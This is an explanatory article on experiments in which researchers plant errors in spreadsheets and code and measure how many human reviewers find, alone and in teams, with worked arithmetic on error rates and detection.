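# How well human reviewers find planted errors in spreadsheets and documents

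## What a seeded-error study measures

Some cells in a spreadsheet hold numbers that a person has typed in, and others hold formulas that calculate new numbers from those. Because formulas feed other formulas, one wrong cell can make the final figure wrong, and that is usually the figure people act on. The usual safeguard is to have somebody read the sheet before anyone relies on it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested this safeguard by planting errors in spreadsheets, giving the sheets to reviewers and counting how many of the errors they find. They have run similar tests with computer programs and ordinary text.

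Most of the spreadsheet experiments date from 1993 to 2010, and many trace back to Raymond Panko, a business-school professor at the University of Hawaii. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, counted nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the errors on average. The results matter wherever a person must approve work before it is used, whether a colleague or an AI system did the work.

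### Why plant errors at all

Researchers call a planted error a seeded error, and an error that somebody made while doing real or experimental work a natural error. They plant errors so that they can calculate the detection rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. In real work, nobody knows how many errors are present. Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, describes an audit that Hicks, of the telephone company NYNEX, had reported to him, in which a three-person team went through 3,856 cells of a working spreadsheet and found 45 errors. That would be 90% of the errors if the spreadsheet held 50, but only half if it held 90, and the total can't be determined from the audit alone.

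The technique comes from software, where Mills introduced it in 1972 to estimate how many errors a program still contained, according to Aurigemma and Panko's *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). Suppose one tester plants 20 errors, and a colleague finds 15 of them, or three quarters, along with 30 natural errors. If natural errors are just as easy to spot as planted ones, the colleague has found three quarters of those too, so the program had about 40 natural errors and about ten remain.

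The estimate depends heavily on that condition, and seeded errors tend to be simpler than natural ones. According to the software literature that Aurigemma and Panko review, seeders favour faults that are easy to define and overlook some kinds that occur naturally, and seeding has predicted the remaining easy errors well but the hard ones badly. If the colleague in the example had found only half of the natural errors, 30 would remain instead of 10. A good set of seeds should therefore follow a classification of known errors, mix the types in realistic proportions, and account for how visible each error is. Aurigemma and Panko looked at two earlier seeded tests of spreadsheet-checking software and found that neither met this standard. Both had few errors of subject knowledge and few missing pieces of logic.

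Spreadsheet experiments on reviewers use seeded errors for a more limited purpose than Mills did. The sheet has no other errors, so the share a reviewer finds directly measures the reviewer's performance on that sheet. It doesn't show whether the same reviewer would do as well on the errors in a real workbook.

### From a correct sheet to a score

The experimenter first needs a spreadsheet that is indisputably correct. Panko's "Wall" problem, which he wrote for an experiment on building spreadsheets, has such an answer. A contractor must bid for a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick, in brick or lava rock. A crew of two works three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for fringe benefits. Brick costs $2 per cubic foot and lava rock $3, and the bid must add a 30% profit margin to cost. The model answer takes 25 cells. The 48 hours of labour cost $576 with benefits and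 the 240 cubic feet of brick cost $480, so the bid is $1,373 for brick. For lava rock, it is $1,685.

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a single sheet for 60 students to inspect, first alone and then in groups of three. Bishop and McDaid (2007), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, adapted a three-worksheet model from an earlier experiment by Howe and Simkin. Their version had a set number of errors in each category, including four clerical errors such as misspelled words.

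The answer key needs a counting rule as well. If someone enters the wrong wage in the wall sheet, nine later cells will be wrong too. Almost all researchers count this as one error, in the cell where it arose. Counting every affected cell instead can change results by a factor of ten. In an audit of 50 working spreadsheets by Powell and colleagues, 1.79% of 270,722 formulas were wrong, but *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that a single instance of error covered about ten cells on average.

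Studies differ in what reviewers are told beforehand and how they handle the errors they find. Aurigemma and Panko told students only that the spreadsheet might be correct or might contain one or more errors. For each error they found, the students wrote down the cell, described the error and said how they would fix it, but did not change the spreadsheet. Bishop and McDaid asked their 13 professionals and 34 students to correct each error directly in the spreadsheet.

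These two instructions measure slightly different things. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2008) uses Jambon's stages of repair: a person has to notice that something is wrong, explain what it is, plan a remedy and carry it out. The detection rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds, and the correction rate is the share that a reviewer both finds and repairs properly, so the correction rate can never be higher than the detection rate.

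Researchers then score the reviewer's marks against the key. Say the sheet has eight seeded errors and a reviewer marks seven cells, five of them seeded. That makes five hits, three misses and two false alarms, which are correct items marked as wrong. The detection rate is five in eight, or 63%. If the reviewer properly repairs four of the eight errors, the correction rate is 50%. Studies also need to report false alarms, because a reviewer who marks every cell in the sheet has a detection rate of 100%.

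Reviewers can also add errors while trying to fix them. When Panko gave students their own wall spreadsheets back to check, one student began with two errors and ended with three. No student with a correct spreadsheet changed it, which is reassuring about false alarms.

Experimenters can also get an exact count of errors without planting them. They have people build spreadsheets from a word problem with a known solution, identify every error, and give those spreadsheets to reviewers. Aurigemma and Panko did this, and in *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko advises other researchers to do the same and avoid seeding altogether. But this method gives experimenters less control. Different reviewers face different errors, and some kinds occur too rarely to draw many conclusions about them. Of the 97 natural errors in Aurigemma and Panko's 44 spreadsheets, only 16 were clear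 errors of execution.

### Mechanical, logic and omission errors

Most of these studies sort errors into three types, following a scheme that Panko and his colleague Halverson drew up in the 1990s. The scheme covers errors that make a result wrong but excludes poor practice that does no immediate harm, such as typing a tax rate into the middle of a formula.

A mechanical error is a slip in execution, such as mistyping a number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. If the builder of the wall sheet types a wage of $19 instead of the intended $10, the brick bid rises from $1,373 to $2,047. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, reports that mistyped numbers have been quite rare in experiments.

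A logic error is a formula that does what its builder intended but is based on wrong reasoning or wrong knowledge of the subject. For example, if the builder wrongly believes that the 30% margin applies only to materials, the brick bid comes out at $1,200, even though the formula refers to all the cells the builder intended.

An omission error occurs when the builder leaves out something the model needs. If the builder forgets that the crew has two members, for example, the sheet counts half the labour and the bid drops to $998. No cell looks wrong, so a reviewer can find the error only by checking the sheet against the description of the job. In Panko's experiment, 72 students built the wall sheet and made 30 errors in total, 11 of which were this omission.

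When Panko and Halverson independently classified 209 errors from one of their experiments, they disagreed only about adding expenses to revenue to get income, a mistake three people had made. One called it a logic error and the other a mechanical error, and they settled on mechanical. Agreement is harder with a finished workbook, because a mechanical error and a logic error can produce the same formula. *Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) still uses the three types but notes that no classification is generally accepted, since a scheme that suits one purpose may not suit another.

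The mix of error types also depends heavily on the task. Of the 30 errors in the wall sheets, 17 were omissions, 13 were logic errors and none was clearly mechanical. Panko reports that on a different problem, 45% were logic errors, 31% omissions and 23% mechanical errors. Experimenters therefore have difficulty planting errors in realistic proportions, and the average detection rate depends partly on the mix they choose.

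### Cell error rates and how they compound

How much work a reviewer faces depends on how often builders make errors. The cell error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cells that hold numbers or formulas. The 72 wall sheets have 25 such cells each, or 1,800 in total, so 30 errors give a rate of 1.7%.

That sounds harmless, but 27 of the 72 sheets, or 38%, had a wrong result. The link between the two figures is a short piece of probability. If each cell has a chance e of being wrong, it has a chance 1 − e of being right. If cells go wrong independently, a chain of n cells is right throughout with probability (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times. The chance E of at least one error in the chain is whatever is left:

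E = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If each cell has a 2% chance of containing an error, a chain of 25 cells has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a chain of 100 cells has an 87% chance.

| Cell error rate | 10 cells | 25 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% |

The formula predicts that 34% of the wall sheets will be wrong, close to the 38% that were. Panko's papers sometimes misstate the calculation. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives the chance of an error as C^N, but if C is the accuracy per formula, C^N is the chance of no error. The table beside it has the right figures. *Hitting the Wall* puts the chance of error at close to 100% for a 1% error rate over ten or twenty cells, but it is about 10% for ten cells and 18% for twenty.

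The formula is a rough guide because it treats every cell as equally risky. *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) argues that the error rate should rise with the complexity of the cell. If one person lays out a calculation in nine simple cells and another fits it into five dense ones, a flat 2% error rate per cell gives the dense version a 10% chance of containing an error and the simple version 17%. The dense version looks safer only because it has fewer cells. Copied formulas raise a similar problem, and the usual practice is to count a formula once, however many times the builder copies it.

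Typical error rates are higher than the wall sheets suggest, because Panko designed that problem to be easy. Across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, Panko puts the average at 3.9%. Large collections of industrial code inspections show errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of program lines, so spreadsheet builders are not unusually careless. Rates vary widely between studies, partly because the studies count errors differently. In Panko's 2000 table, the rates for people working alone range from 1.1%, for business students with considerable spreadsheet experience on the wall problem, to 21%, in a study that looked only at formula cells and recorded errors before anyone could correct them. Across all the experiments in that table, 51% of the spreadsheets contained an error, though most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells.

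If a spreadsheet has a 2% error rate and a reviewer finds 60% of the errors, fixes those correctly and adds no new ones, the error rate falls to 0.8%. By the same formula, the chance of at least one error in a 100-cell chain falls from 87% to 55%.

### Why finding errors is harder than avoiding them

In Panko's summary, people write 95% to 99% of cells correctly but find well under 95% of the errors when they check. Part of this gap arises because the two rates have different denominators. Writing accuracy is the share of all cells that are correct, and most cells are easy, whereas the detection rate is the share of wrong cells that the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds one of two errors in a 100-cell sheet, with no false alarms, has judged 99 cells correctly but has a detection rate of 50%.

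The rest of the gap is real, and much of it comes from selection. Builders catch many of their own errors as they work, so reviewers see only the errors that remain. In a 1984 study that Panko describes, Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems. The students made 327 errors. About six in ten were slips of execution, such as a botched calculation, and the students caught 83% of those unprompted. They caught 48% of their errors in choosing a solution method. They noticed none of the steps they had skipped, so skipped steps rose from 9% of all errors to 29% of those left in the finished work.

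The errors that survive are also hard to notice. Unlike a faulty program, which often crashes, a faulty spreadsheet usually just shows a number, and $998 looks as plausible in a bid as $1,373. Allwood's students had no suspicion of many of the errors they missed. Panko connects this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast thinking, which produces wrong answers with the same feeling of confidence as right ones. The students did find some other errors they had not suspected, by rechecking work that seemed fine.

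## Experiments on people checking a spreadsheet alone

### Small sheets with a few errors

*An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (Galletta, Abraham and colleagues, 1993) describes one of the earliest experiments, in which 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students looked for errors in six small spreadsheets. Each sheet had at most two errors, all simple and conspicuous, but the volunteers found only about 55% of them.

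Galletta's team separated mistakes about the subject from mistakes in using the program, which roughly correspond to logic errors and mechanical errors respectively. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) gives misunderstanding depreciation as an example of the first kind and entering the wrong cell in a depreciation function as an example of the second. The volunteers found 65% of the mechanical errors but only 46% of the logic errors.

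Aurigemma and Panko later measured almost the same gap with natural errors. Students checking spreadsheets that other students had built found 69% of the errors where the builder had carried out a sound plan badly, and 48% of the errors where the plan itself was wrong. Aurigemma and Panko's explanation is that a wrong plan exists in the builder's head and may leave no trace in the spreadsheet.

In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues then tested whether the way a spreadsheet is presented affects how well people find errors. They had 113 MBA students search a one-page spreadsheet for eight planted errors. Four groups each worked with a different combination of paper or screen, and formulas or only the final numbers. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result.

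The students found 51% of the errors. Those who worked on paper found 55%, and those who worked on a screen found 45%. The paper groups also took longer, and the extra time may have helped them more than the paper did.

Seeing the formulas made no discernible difference. That is surprising, because a reviewer who sees only numbers can't look up which cells a total includes. Perhaps most of the errors were visible in the numbers alone, or perhaps the students who had the formulas didn't read them closely. The special printout didn't help students find more errors either, though it seemed to reduce false alarms.

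Panko's 1999 experiment produced a somewhat higher rate. His 60 students, working alone before they met in groups, found 63% of eight errors, or about five each. Panko had tried to prevent hasty inspection, which may have raised the rate, but he also used a different spreadsheet and different students.

Even at that rate, a reviewer will rarely find every error. A reviewer with an independent 63% chance of finding each of eight errors will find all eight about one time in 40. At Galletta's 51%, the reviewer will find them all about one time in 200. Panko reports that nobody found all the errors in either of Galletta's experiments.

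### Larger sheets and more kinds of error

Howe and Simkin (2006) ran the largest of these experiments. They gave 228 students a workbook with three worksheets, covering a company's payroll, its office expenses and a projection of future costs. The students found 67% of the errors, the highest overall rate reported for students in these experiments.

The 67% average is hard to reconcile with Howe and Simkin's rates for each type of error, which Bishop and McDaid quote. Students found 66% of clerical errors, 60% of violations of company rules, 72% of data entry errors and 54% of formula errors. Only the data entry rate is above 67%, so the average could reach 67% only if formula errors made up at most about 28% of all the errors.

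Bishop and McDaid's adapted workbook had 42 errors, of which 26 were formula errors. They describe it as almost identical to the original, with six fewer clerical errors and five more of other kinds, so the original had 43 errors, including ten clerical errors and at least 21 formula errors. The quoted rates imply that students found at most 61% of the errors overall, which is the figure if all five added errors were formula errors. Either the total or one of the rates by type is wrong, or Howe and Simkin calculated their average in some other way.

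Bishop and McDaid's totals agree with their correction rates for each type of error. The table shows the share of errors that their 13 professionals and 34 students corrected, next to the share that Howe and Simkin's students found.

| Type of error | Errors in Bishop and McDaid's workbook | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students | Found by Howe and Simkin's students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
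| Clerical, such as a misspelling | 4 | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| Rule violation, such as overtime pay for someone not entitled to it | 4 | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Data entry, such as a number stored as text | 8 | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Formula, such as a wrong range | 26 | 79% | 63% | 54% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% | 67% |

How many clerical errors reviewers find depends heavily on what they think they are looking for. Howe and Simkin told their students that the workbook might contain spelling errors, and the students found two thirds of them. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in such errors, and most of the professionals considered them irrelevant. Excluding clerical errors, Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected 77% of the errors and their students 63%.

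Rates also varied widely among the formula errors. One formula was meant to display a warning when expenses went over 70,000, but its limit was set to 7,000. Instructions on the sheet gave the right figure, yet only 38% of the professionals corrected the error, compared with 58% of the students.

Another formula was wrong in two ways. It referred to the wrong cell on a different worksheet, and it multiplied the value by four, although the figure it needed was already yearly. Again 38% of the professionals repaired it correctly. Another 46% noticed that something was wrong but repaired it incorrectly, two thirds of them by changing the reference and leaving the multiplication in. About 85% of the professionals therefore detected the error, but fewer than half of those corrected it. Only 12% of the students repaired it correctly.

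Aurigemma and Panko summarise a master's thesis from Massey University in New Zealand in which Anderson (2004) recorded the results for each error. He enlarged one of Galletta's spreadsheets and gave it to 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for 6.8 years on average. They worked in a simulation of Excel that logged their actions. They found 37% of the errors, well below the rate for most of the student groups.

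| Error in Anderson's spreadsheet | Found by |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| Range is incorrect | 57% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% |
| Operations happen in the wrong order | 57% |
| The number 25 typed in place of the cell C25 | 55% |
| Range is incomplete | 52% |
| Error in a COUNTIF function, which counts the cells that meet a condition | 51% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
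| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Formula sums values that it should not sum | 17% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Error in another COUNTIF function | 8% |
| Error in a VLOOKUP function, which finds a value in a table | 6% |
| Year 2000 problem with a date | 2% |

Panko reports 14 errors, but the list has 15, and the average of 37% is consistent with the list. No participant found all the errors. More than 40% of these experienced users missed even the easiest one.

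Some of the hardest errors to find are invisible in normal use. Only 15% of people noticed a number stored as text, which can look exactly like any other number. The checking programs that Anderson tested had an average score of 82% on that error. The low rates for VLOOKUP and one of the COUNTIF errors may have a different cause, since a reviewer has to know how such a function works to spot its misuse. But people found the other COUNTIF error about six times as often, so unfamiliarity with the function can't be the whole explanation.

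The omitted variable was the easiest error to find, which is also surprising because omission errors usually escape notice. If a variable missing from a formula appears elsewhere on the sheet, a reviewer can compare the two. This comparison was impossible for the missing crew member in the wall sheet.

### Whether expertise helps

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether experience makes people much better at finding errors. If it does, an organisation could solve much of the problem by choosing its reviewers well. Galletta and colleagues found in 1993 that spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but were no better at finding formula errors. Accountants found more of the accounting errors than MBA students did, but were no faster. People with expertise in both spreadsheets and accounting found the most errors in the shortest time.

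In Bishop and McDaid's experiment, by contrast, the professionals corrected 16 percentage points more of the formula errors than the students and 20 points more of the rule violations. They took 28 minutes on average, compared with 36 for the students.

Bishop and McDaid suggest that the difference arises because Galletta relied on participants' own accounts of their expertise, whereas they recruited people who were known to use spreadsheets at work. People who misjudge their own skill would be placed in the wrong group, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. If experts really found 16 percentage points more of the formula errors, but a quarter of the people in each group belonged in the other one, the measured difference would be only eight points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

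This can explain only part of the conflict. The people who called themselves experts were faster, so their self-ratings reflected their skill to some extent.

Small samples are another possible explanation. In *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) tested only 13 professionals, so a few unusually good ones could have produced the professionals' lead over the students. They checked this with two statistical tests, one of which suits small groups with irregular scores. If professionals and students were equally good at correcting formula errors, a lead this large would occur less than 1% of the time by either test. For rule violations, the figures were 2.4% and 0.5%. The differences for data entry and clerical errors could easily be chance.

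Galletta's result is more vulnerable to this problem because he found no difference, and a small experiment can miss one that exists. His participants had at most 12 errors to find. If half of those were formula errors, finding one more or one fewer would change a person's formula-error score by 17 percentage points, about the same as the gap between Bishop and McDaid's two groups.

But Bishop and McDaid's professionals differed from the students in more than spreadsheet skills. They had agreed individually to take part, received the workbook by email and had no time limit, while the students did the task in a 60-minute class. Eight of the 13 professionals were accountants. Bishop and McDaid argue that subject knowledge mattered little, because the workbook was simple and the students were studying accounting and finance. Still, someone who has dealt with real payrolls may be quicker to notice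 overtime pay that looks wrong.

The two experiments also grouped errors differently and measured different things. Galletta separated accounting errors from errors in using the program, whereas Bishop and McDaid grouped wrong ranges and illogical formulas together as formula errors. Better accounting knowledge could therefore have helped the professionals on formula errors in Bishop and McDaid's experiment. That experiment also counted corrections, so part of the professionals' lead may come from being better at repairs. On the formula that referred to another worksheet, the professionals clearly had more trouble correcting the error than finding it.

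Other evidence on experience is mixed. In *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users*, Purser and Chadwick (2008) posted online a simple spreadsheet for calculating the cost of a wall. It contained seven seeded errors, and they asked professionals and students to find each error and name its type. Experienced users found a much higher percentage of the errors than novices did. Purser and Chadwick discarded the responses of anyone who found no errors, after some of these people said they had given up. If novices gave up more often, the true advantage of experience was larger than reported.

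Powell and colleagues report that no characteristic of the participants in Howe and Simkin's experiment significantly predicted their detection rates by type of error. Thorne and Ball (2009), in *A Review of Spreadsheet Error Reduction Techniques*, report instead that age, academic ability and level of education all improved detection. Both accounts may be right if these traits affected the total score but had no clear effect on the detection rate for any one type of error.

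Thorne and Ball also describe an exercise at the 2007 conference of the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group. Nine people each spent an hour checking a simple spreadsheet with seeded errors, and they found 43% of the errors on average. With nine people and one sheet, the exercise is weak evidence about experts in general, but like Anderson's result, it shows that experienced people can score lower on one sheet than students do on another.

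Practice at finding errors may help more than general experience with spreadsheets. Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001), in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection*, gave people two spreadsheets that required no specialist knowledge. How well they found errors depended on the type of error, how prominent it was and how much they had already practised looking for errors. Powell and colleagues report that practice helped more with logic and omission errors than with mechanical ones, which is encouraging because logic and omission errors are usually harder to find.

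Telling reviewers what types of error exist has had less consistent results. In a second online exercise, Purser and Chadwick gave participants a classification of errors. Participants found more flaws that do no immediate harm, such as a number typed into the middle of a formula. But Powell and colleagues point out that the same people found fewer errors that make a result wrong. Some participants had also asked for feedback on the first exercise, and that feedback explained both its errors and the classification, so their results in the second exercise reflect practice as well as the classification.

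The experiments suggest that knowing the subject helps people find errors that depend on it, and that spreadsheet skill makes them faster. Whether spreadsheet skill also helps them find more formula errors is unsettled. Bishop and McDaid have the better evidence that working professionals outperform students, but their experiment can't separate spreadsheet skill from the other effects of having a job. Their professionals still left more than a quarter of the errors in place. Overall, the professionals scored 14 percentage points higher than the students, but their own results varied more by type of error, from 17% for clerical errors to 85% for rule violations.

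### Checking one's own work

In most of these experiments, people checked a spreadsheet that someone else had made, but at work people often check spreadsheets they built themselves. Purser and Chadwick found that over 85% of the spreadsheet users in their survey had also developed the spreadsheets they used.

The main evidence comes from the wall experiment, which Panko published in 1996 and again with his colleague Sprague in 1998. After the students built their sheets, Panko spent 20 minutes teaching most of them to find errors, then asked them to check their own work without telling them whether it had any. Of the 19 students in this group whose sheets were wrong, three (16%) ended up with a correct one and 12 changed nothing.

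While 16% of the students succeeded, the group corrected four of the 21 errors, or about 19%. Two of the 19 sheets contained two errors and the others one. The three successful students corrected one error each, and another student corrected one of two. The detection rate may have been higher, because several students made changes that did not produce the right answer, and some of them may have noticed a real error but repaired it badly.

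Either figure is far below the 50% to 67% that students achieved on sheets with seeded errors. But the errors differed too, since many were omissions and the builders had already missed all of them once. A fairer comparison is with Aurigemma and Panko's students, who found 56% of the natural errors in other people's sheets. Those spreadsheets were income statements, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that natural errors alone don't explain why Panko's students did so badly.

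Panko suggests that people may find their own errors harder to see because the thinking that led to an error may persist during the check. A builder who believes that the 30% profit margin applies only to materials will read the formula, see that it applies the margin to materials, and approve it. Another reader may not share that belief and so may notice the error. Panko compares this with proofreading, where people generally have more trouble finding errors in their own typing than in somebody else's.

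His other reason is that novices often build sheets that are hard to read, whereas experimenters usually plant errors in well-designed ones. A novice may, for example, put quantity, price and revenue into one cell instead of three. Poor design would make any reviewer's work harder, including a colleague's, so this reason does not show that builders are worse at checking their own work.

A builder can also repeat an omission during the check. Someone who has forgotten that the crew has two members will expect 24 hours of labour, which is what the sheet shows. If people are unaware of most of their errors, as Panko argues in another paper, builders also won't usually have a particular cell in mind to recheck.

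Using a spreadsheet doesn't reliably reveal its errors either. Powell and colleagues describe an experiment by Teo and Tan in which 70 people built a spreadsheet and then changed some of its inputs to see how the results would differ. Only 13 corrected any errors while changing the inputs. They removed 39% of the mechanical errors and 30% of the logic and omission errors, but people also introduced new errors of all three types. Teo and Tan had not asked them to inspect the spreadsheet, so these figures show what people notice during ordinary use, not during a deliberate check.

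None of these experimenters randomly assigned people to check either their own sheet or someone else's copy of the same sheet. Doing so would show how much of the difference comes from having built the sheet. The evidence gives good reason to have somebody else check a spreadsheet, but it doesn't show exactly how much that helps.

### What an average of 60% leaves out

Panko's average detection rate of 60% over nine experiments is a fair summary of how well people found errors in the spreadsheets experimenters gave them, though the individual results vary widely.

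| Experiment | Reviewers | Seeded errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 60 accountants and MBA students | up to 12 | 55% found |
| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 MBA students | 8 | 51% found |
| Panko, 1999 | 60 students | 8 | 63% found |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 experienced users | 15 | 37% found |
| Howe and Simkin, 2006 | 228 students | about 43 | 67% found |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2007 | 13 professionals | 42 | 72% corrected |
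| Bishop and McDaid, 2007 | 34 students | 42 | 58% corrected |
| Conference exercise, 2007 | 9 attendees | not stated | 43% found |

If every participant in the table counts equally, the average is 58%, close to Panko's figure. Howe and Simkin's students make up almost two fifths of the total, so their doubtful 67% strongly affects the average. Their detection rates by error type imply 61% instead, which would lower the average to 56%. That change is small compared with the range of results, from 37% to 72%.

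The average also depends on which errors the experimenters chose. Anderson's 65 participants found 57% of the five easiest errors and 10% of the five hardest. If he had planted only the easy ones, his average would have been close to those in most of the other experiments, while planting only the hard ones would have suggested that checking a spreadsheet is almost useless.

Less extreme differences in the mix of planted errors also change the detection rate. At the rates from Galletta's first experiment, a reviewer would find 60% of the errors in a sheet where three quarters are mechanical and the rest are logic errors, but 51% if three quarters were logic errors. The second mix is closer to the errors people make when building spreadsheets, since logic errors and omissions far outnumbered mechanical errors in both of Panko's building tasks.

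The errors left after a review matter more to someone relying on the spreadsheet than the ones the reviewer found, and the remaining errors are mostly the ones that are hard to find. Suppose a large workbook starts with 50 mechanical errors and 50 logic errors, and a reviewer finds them at the rates in Galletta's study and fixes them correctly. About 18 mechanical errors and 27 logic errors will remain, so the share of logic errors rises from 50% to about 60%. If the errors were as hard to spot as Anderson's VLOOKUP error, the review would remove only about one in 17.

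## Experiments on teams of reviewers

### Groups of three on one spreadsheet

One way to catch more of the hard errors is to have several people check the same spreadsheet. Panko tested this in the second phase of his 1999 experiment. The students, who had found 63% of the errors working alone, met in 20 groups of three and inspected the spreadsheet again. The groups found 83%, missing between one and two of the eight errors on average.

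The whole improvement came from combining the three members' lists, because no group found an error that all three of its members had missed. With 20 groups and eight errors, there were 160 chances for a group to leave out an error that a member had found earlier, and this happened only once. Merging the lists without a meeting would therefore have given almost exactly the same result. Panko questioned whether the group phase was necessary.

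Bishop and McDaid found a similar figure for groups that never met. Their 34 students each corrected a workbook alone. The researchers then combined the results for all 5,984 possible groups of three, counting an error as corrected if at least one member had corrected it. The average group corrected 81% of the errors, compared with 58% for a student alone.

That calculation assumes that a group always adopts the right repair if one member has it, which may be optimistic. More of the professionals made a wrong repair than a right one on the formula that referred to another worksheet, so in a real group, a member with the right repair would sometimes have faced two colleagues with wrong ones.

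### Why three reviewers miss more than expected

If three reviewers each have an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, the chance that all three miss it is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%, so together they should find about 95% of the errors. Panko's groups found 83%. They therefore missed 17%, more than three times the expected share.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats all errors as equally hard to find. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the errors 90% of the time and the other half 36% of the time. The average is still 63%, but three reviewers together will find 99.9% of the easy errors and 74% of the hard ones, or 87% overall. With rates of 95% and 31%, the total drops to 84%, close to what Panko observed. An error that one reviewer has missed is probably a hard one, so the next reviewer will probably miss it too, even if the two never speak to each other.

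Bishop and McDaid's results show the same effect. If all 42 errors had been equally hard, groups of three would have corrected about 93% of them on average, instead of 81%. Differences in skill between the students can't explain the gap, because the 81% is an average over every possible group of three and so depends only on how many students corrected each error.

Some of the gap comes from the clerical errors, which hardly anyone corrected. But the groups would still have reached 89% if the errors within each category had been equally hard, so most of the gap comes from differences in difficulty within the categories. For example, only 12% of the students correctly repaired the formula that referred to another worksheet, so a group of three would include someone with the right repair about 32% of the time.

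Panko found that working in groups helped most with the errors that were hardest to detect, which is consistent with the arithmetic up to a point. In the example with rates of 90% and 36%, adding two reviewers raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points for the easy errors and 38 for the hard ones. The gain is largest for errors that about 42% of individual reviewers find, and it is smaller for harder ones. If 6% of people find an error, as with the VLOOKUP error in Anderson's experiment, a group of three will find it 17% of the time.

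The table shows what larger teams would find, calculated from Anderson's detection rates for 15 errors. The calculation assumes that reviewers work separately and pool everything they find.

| Reviewers | Errors found, using Anderson's rate for each error | Errors found if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 75% |
| 5 | 76% | 90% |
| 10 | 85% | 99% |

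Going from one reviewer to three raises the share of errors found by 29 percentage points, but adding seven more raises it by only 19. Ten reviewers would still miss about one error in seven, mostly the same few: the date problem, the misused functions and the number stored as text.

### Team size in software inspection

Software companies have used team inspections since the 1970s, and researchers have studied them more closely than spreadsheet reviews. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) describes an experiment with 24 groups of three. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reports that individuals in that experiment found 23% of the seeded errors, groups found 44% on average, and the best group found 63%. Groups would have found 54% if the errors had been equally hard to find, so software teams also seem to be limited because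 their members miss the same errors.

Panko's summaries of how well single reviewers inspect software disagree. In 1999, he described his students' 63% detection rate as consistent with past studies of both spreadsheets and program code. In 2007, he wrote that people in code inspection experiments usually find 40% of the defects or fewer. The gap may be partly due to differences in the material reviewed. Some of the experiments he cites for the lower figure used requirements documents, which describe what a program must do, instead of code. A reviewer might well find a smaller share of the faults in a long technical document than in one small spreadsheet.

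He also estimates that a round of team inspection removes 60% to 80% of the errors in software. Johnson and Tjahjono's average group fell well short of that, so the range is better read as what a well-run inspection might achieve than as what to expect from any three people.

The main field experiment on team size took place at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections over 18 months. They randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and gave some pieces of code to two separate teams. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers compared the number found per thousand lines.

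Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Two people who inspected the code separately, each with their own meeting with its author, did about as well as two people on one team. This fits the spreadsheet results, where the benefit came from having another reviewer, not from reviewing together.

The result for teams of four is harder to understand. Individual reviewers found about as many defects in large teams as in small ones, and members of a team rarely found the same defects. Four reviewers should therefore have brought about twice as many defects to the meeting as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that larger teams may have wrongly dismissed some real defects, since they rejected more of the issues their members raised.

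Chance could also have hidden a real difference. A typical inspection covered about 300 lines and, at the median rate, found only about four defects. Only 13 inspections had four reviewers, and the code varied a great deal. *A Family of Empirical Studies*, a 2010 set of slides on this research, reports that the number of reviewers and teams explained about 2% of the variation in defects found, while the code and the people who reviewed it explained about 50%. Although the experiment is good evidence that a second reviewer helps, it is weak evidence that a third and fourth don't.

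### Whether the reviewers need to meet

Studies have produced conflicting estimates of how many defects first come up at the team's meeting. The computer scientist Lawrence Votta found that meetings produced about 5% of the faults reported in 20 design inspections at AT&T. In Porter and colleagues' code inspections, the figure was 30%. Both figures are under half, though many software developers believed that teams found most defects by talking through the code together.

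In 1995, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues looked for the reason in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*. Some developers told them that they searched for defects before the meeting, while others said they read the code only to become familiar with it and left the search until later. Certain developers found many new defects at meetings whichever team they were on.

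The researchers also reviewed their notes, which had enough detail for 40% of the inspections. Reviewers found only 30% of the defects first discovered at those meetings during or just after a visible group discussion. They may have found some of the others because they were looking at the code a second time.

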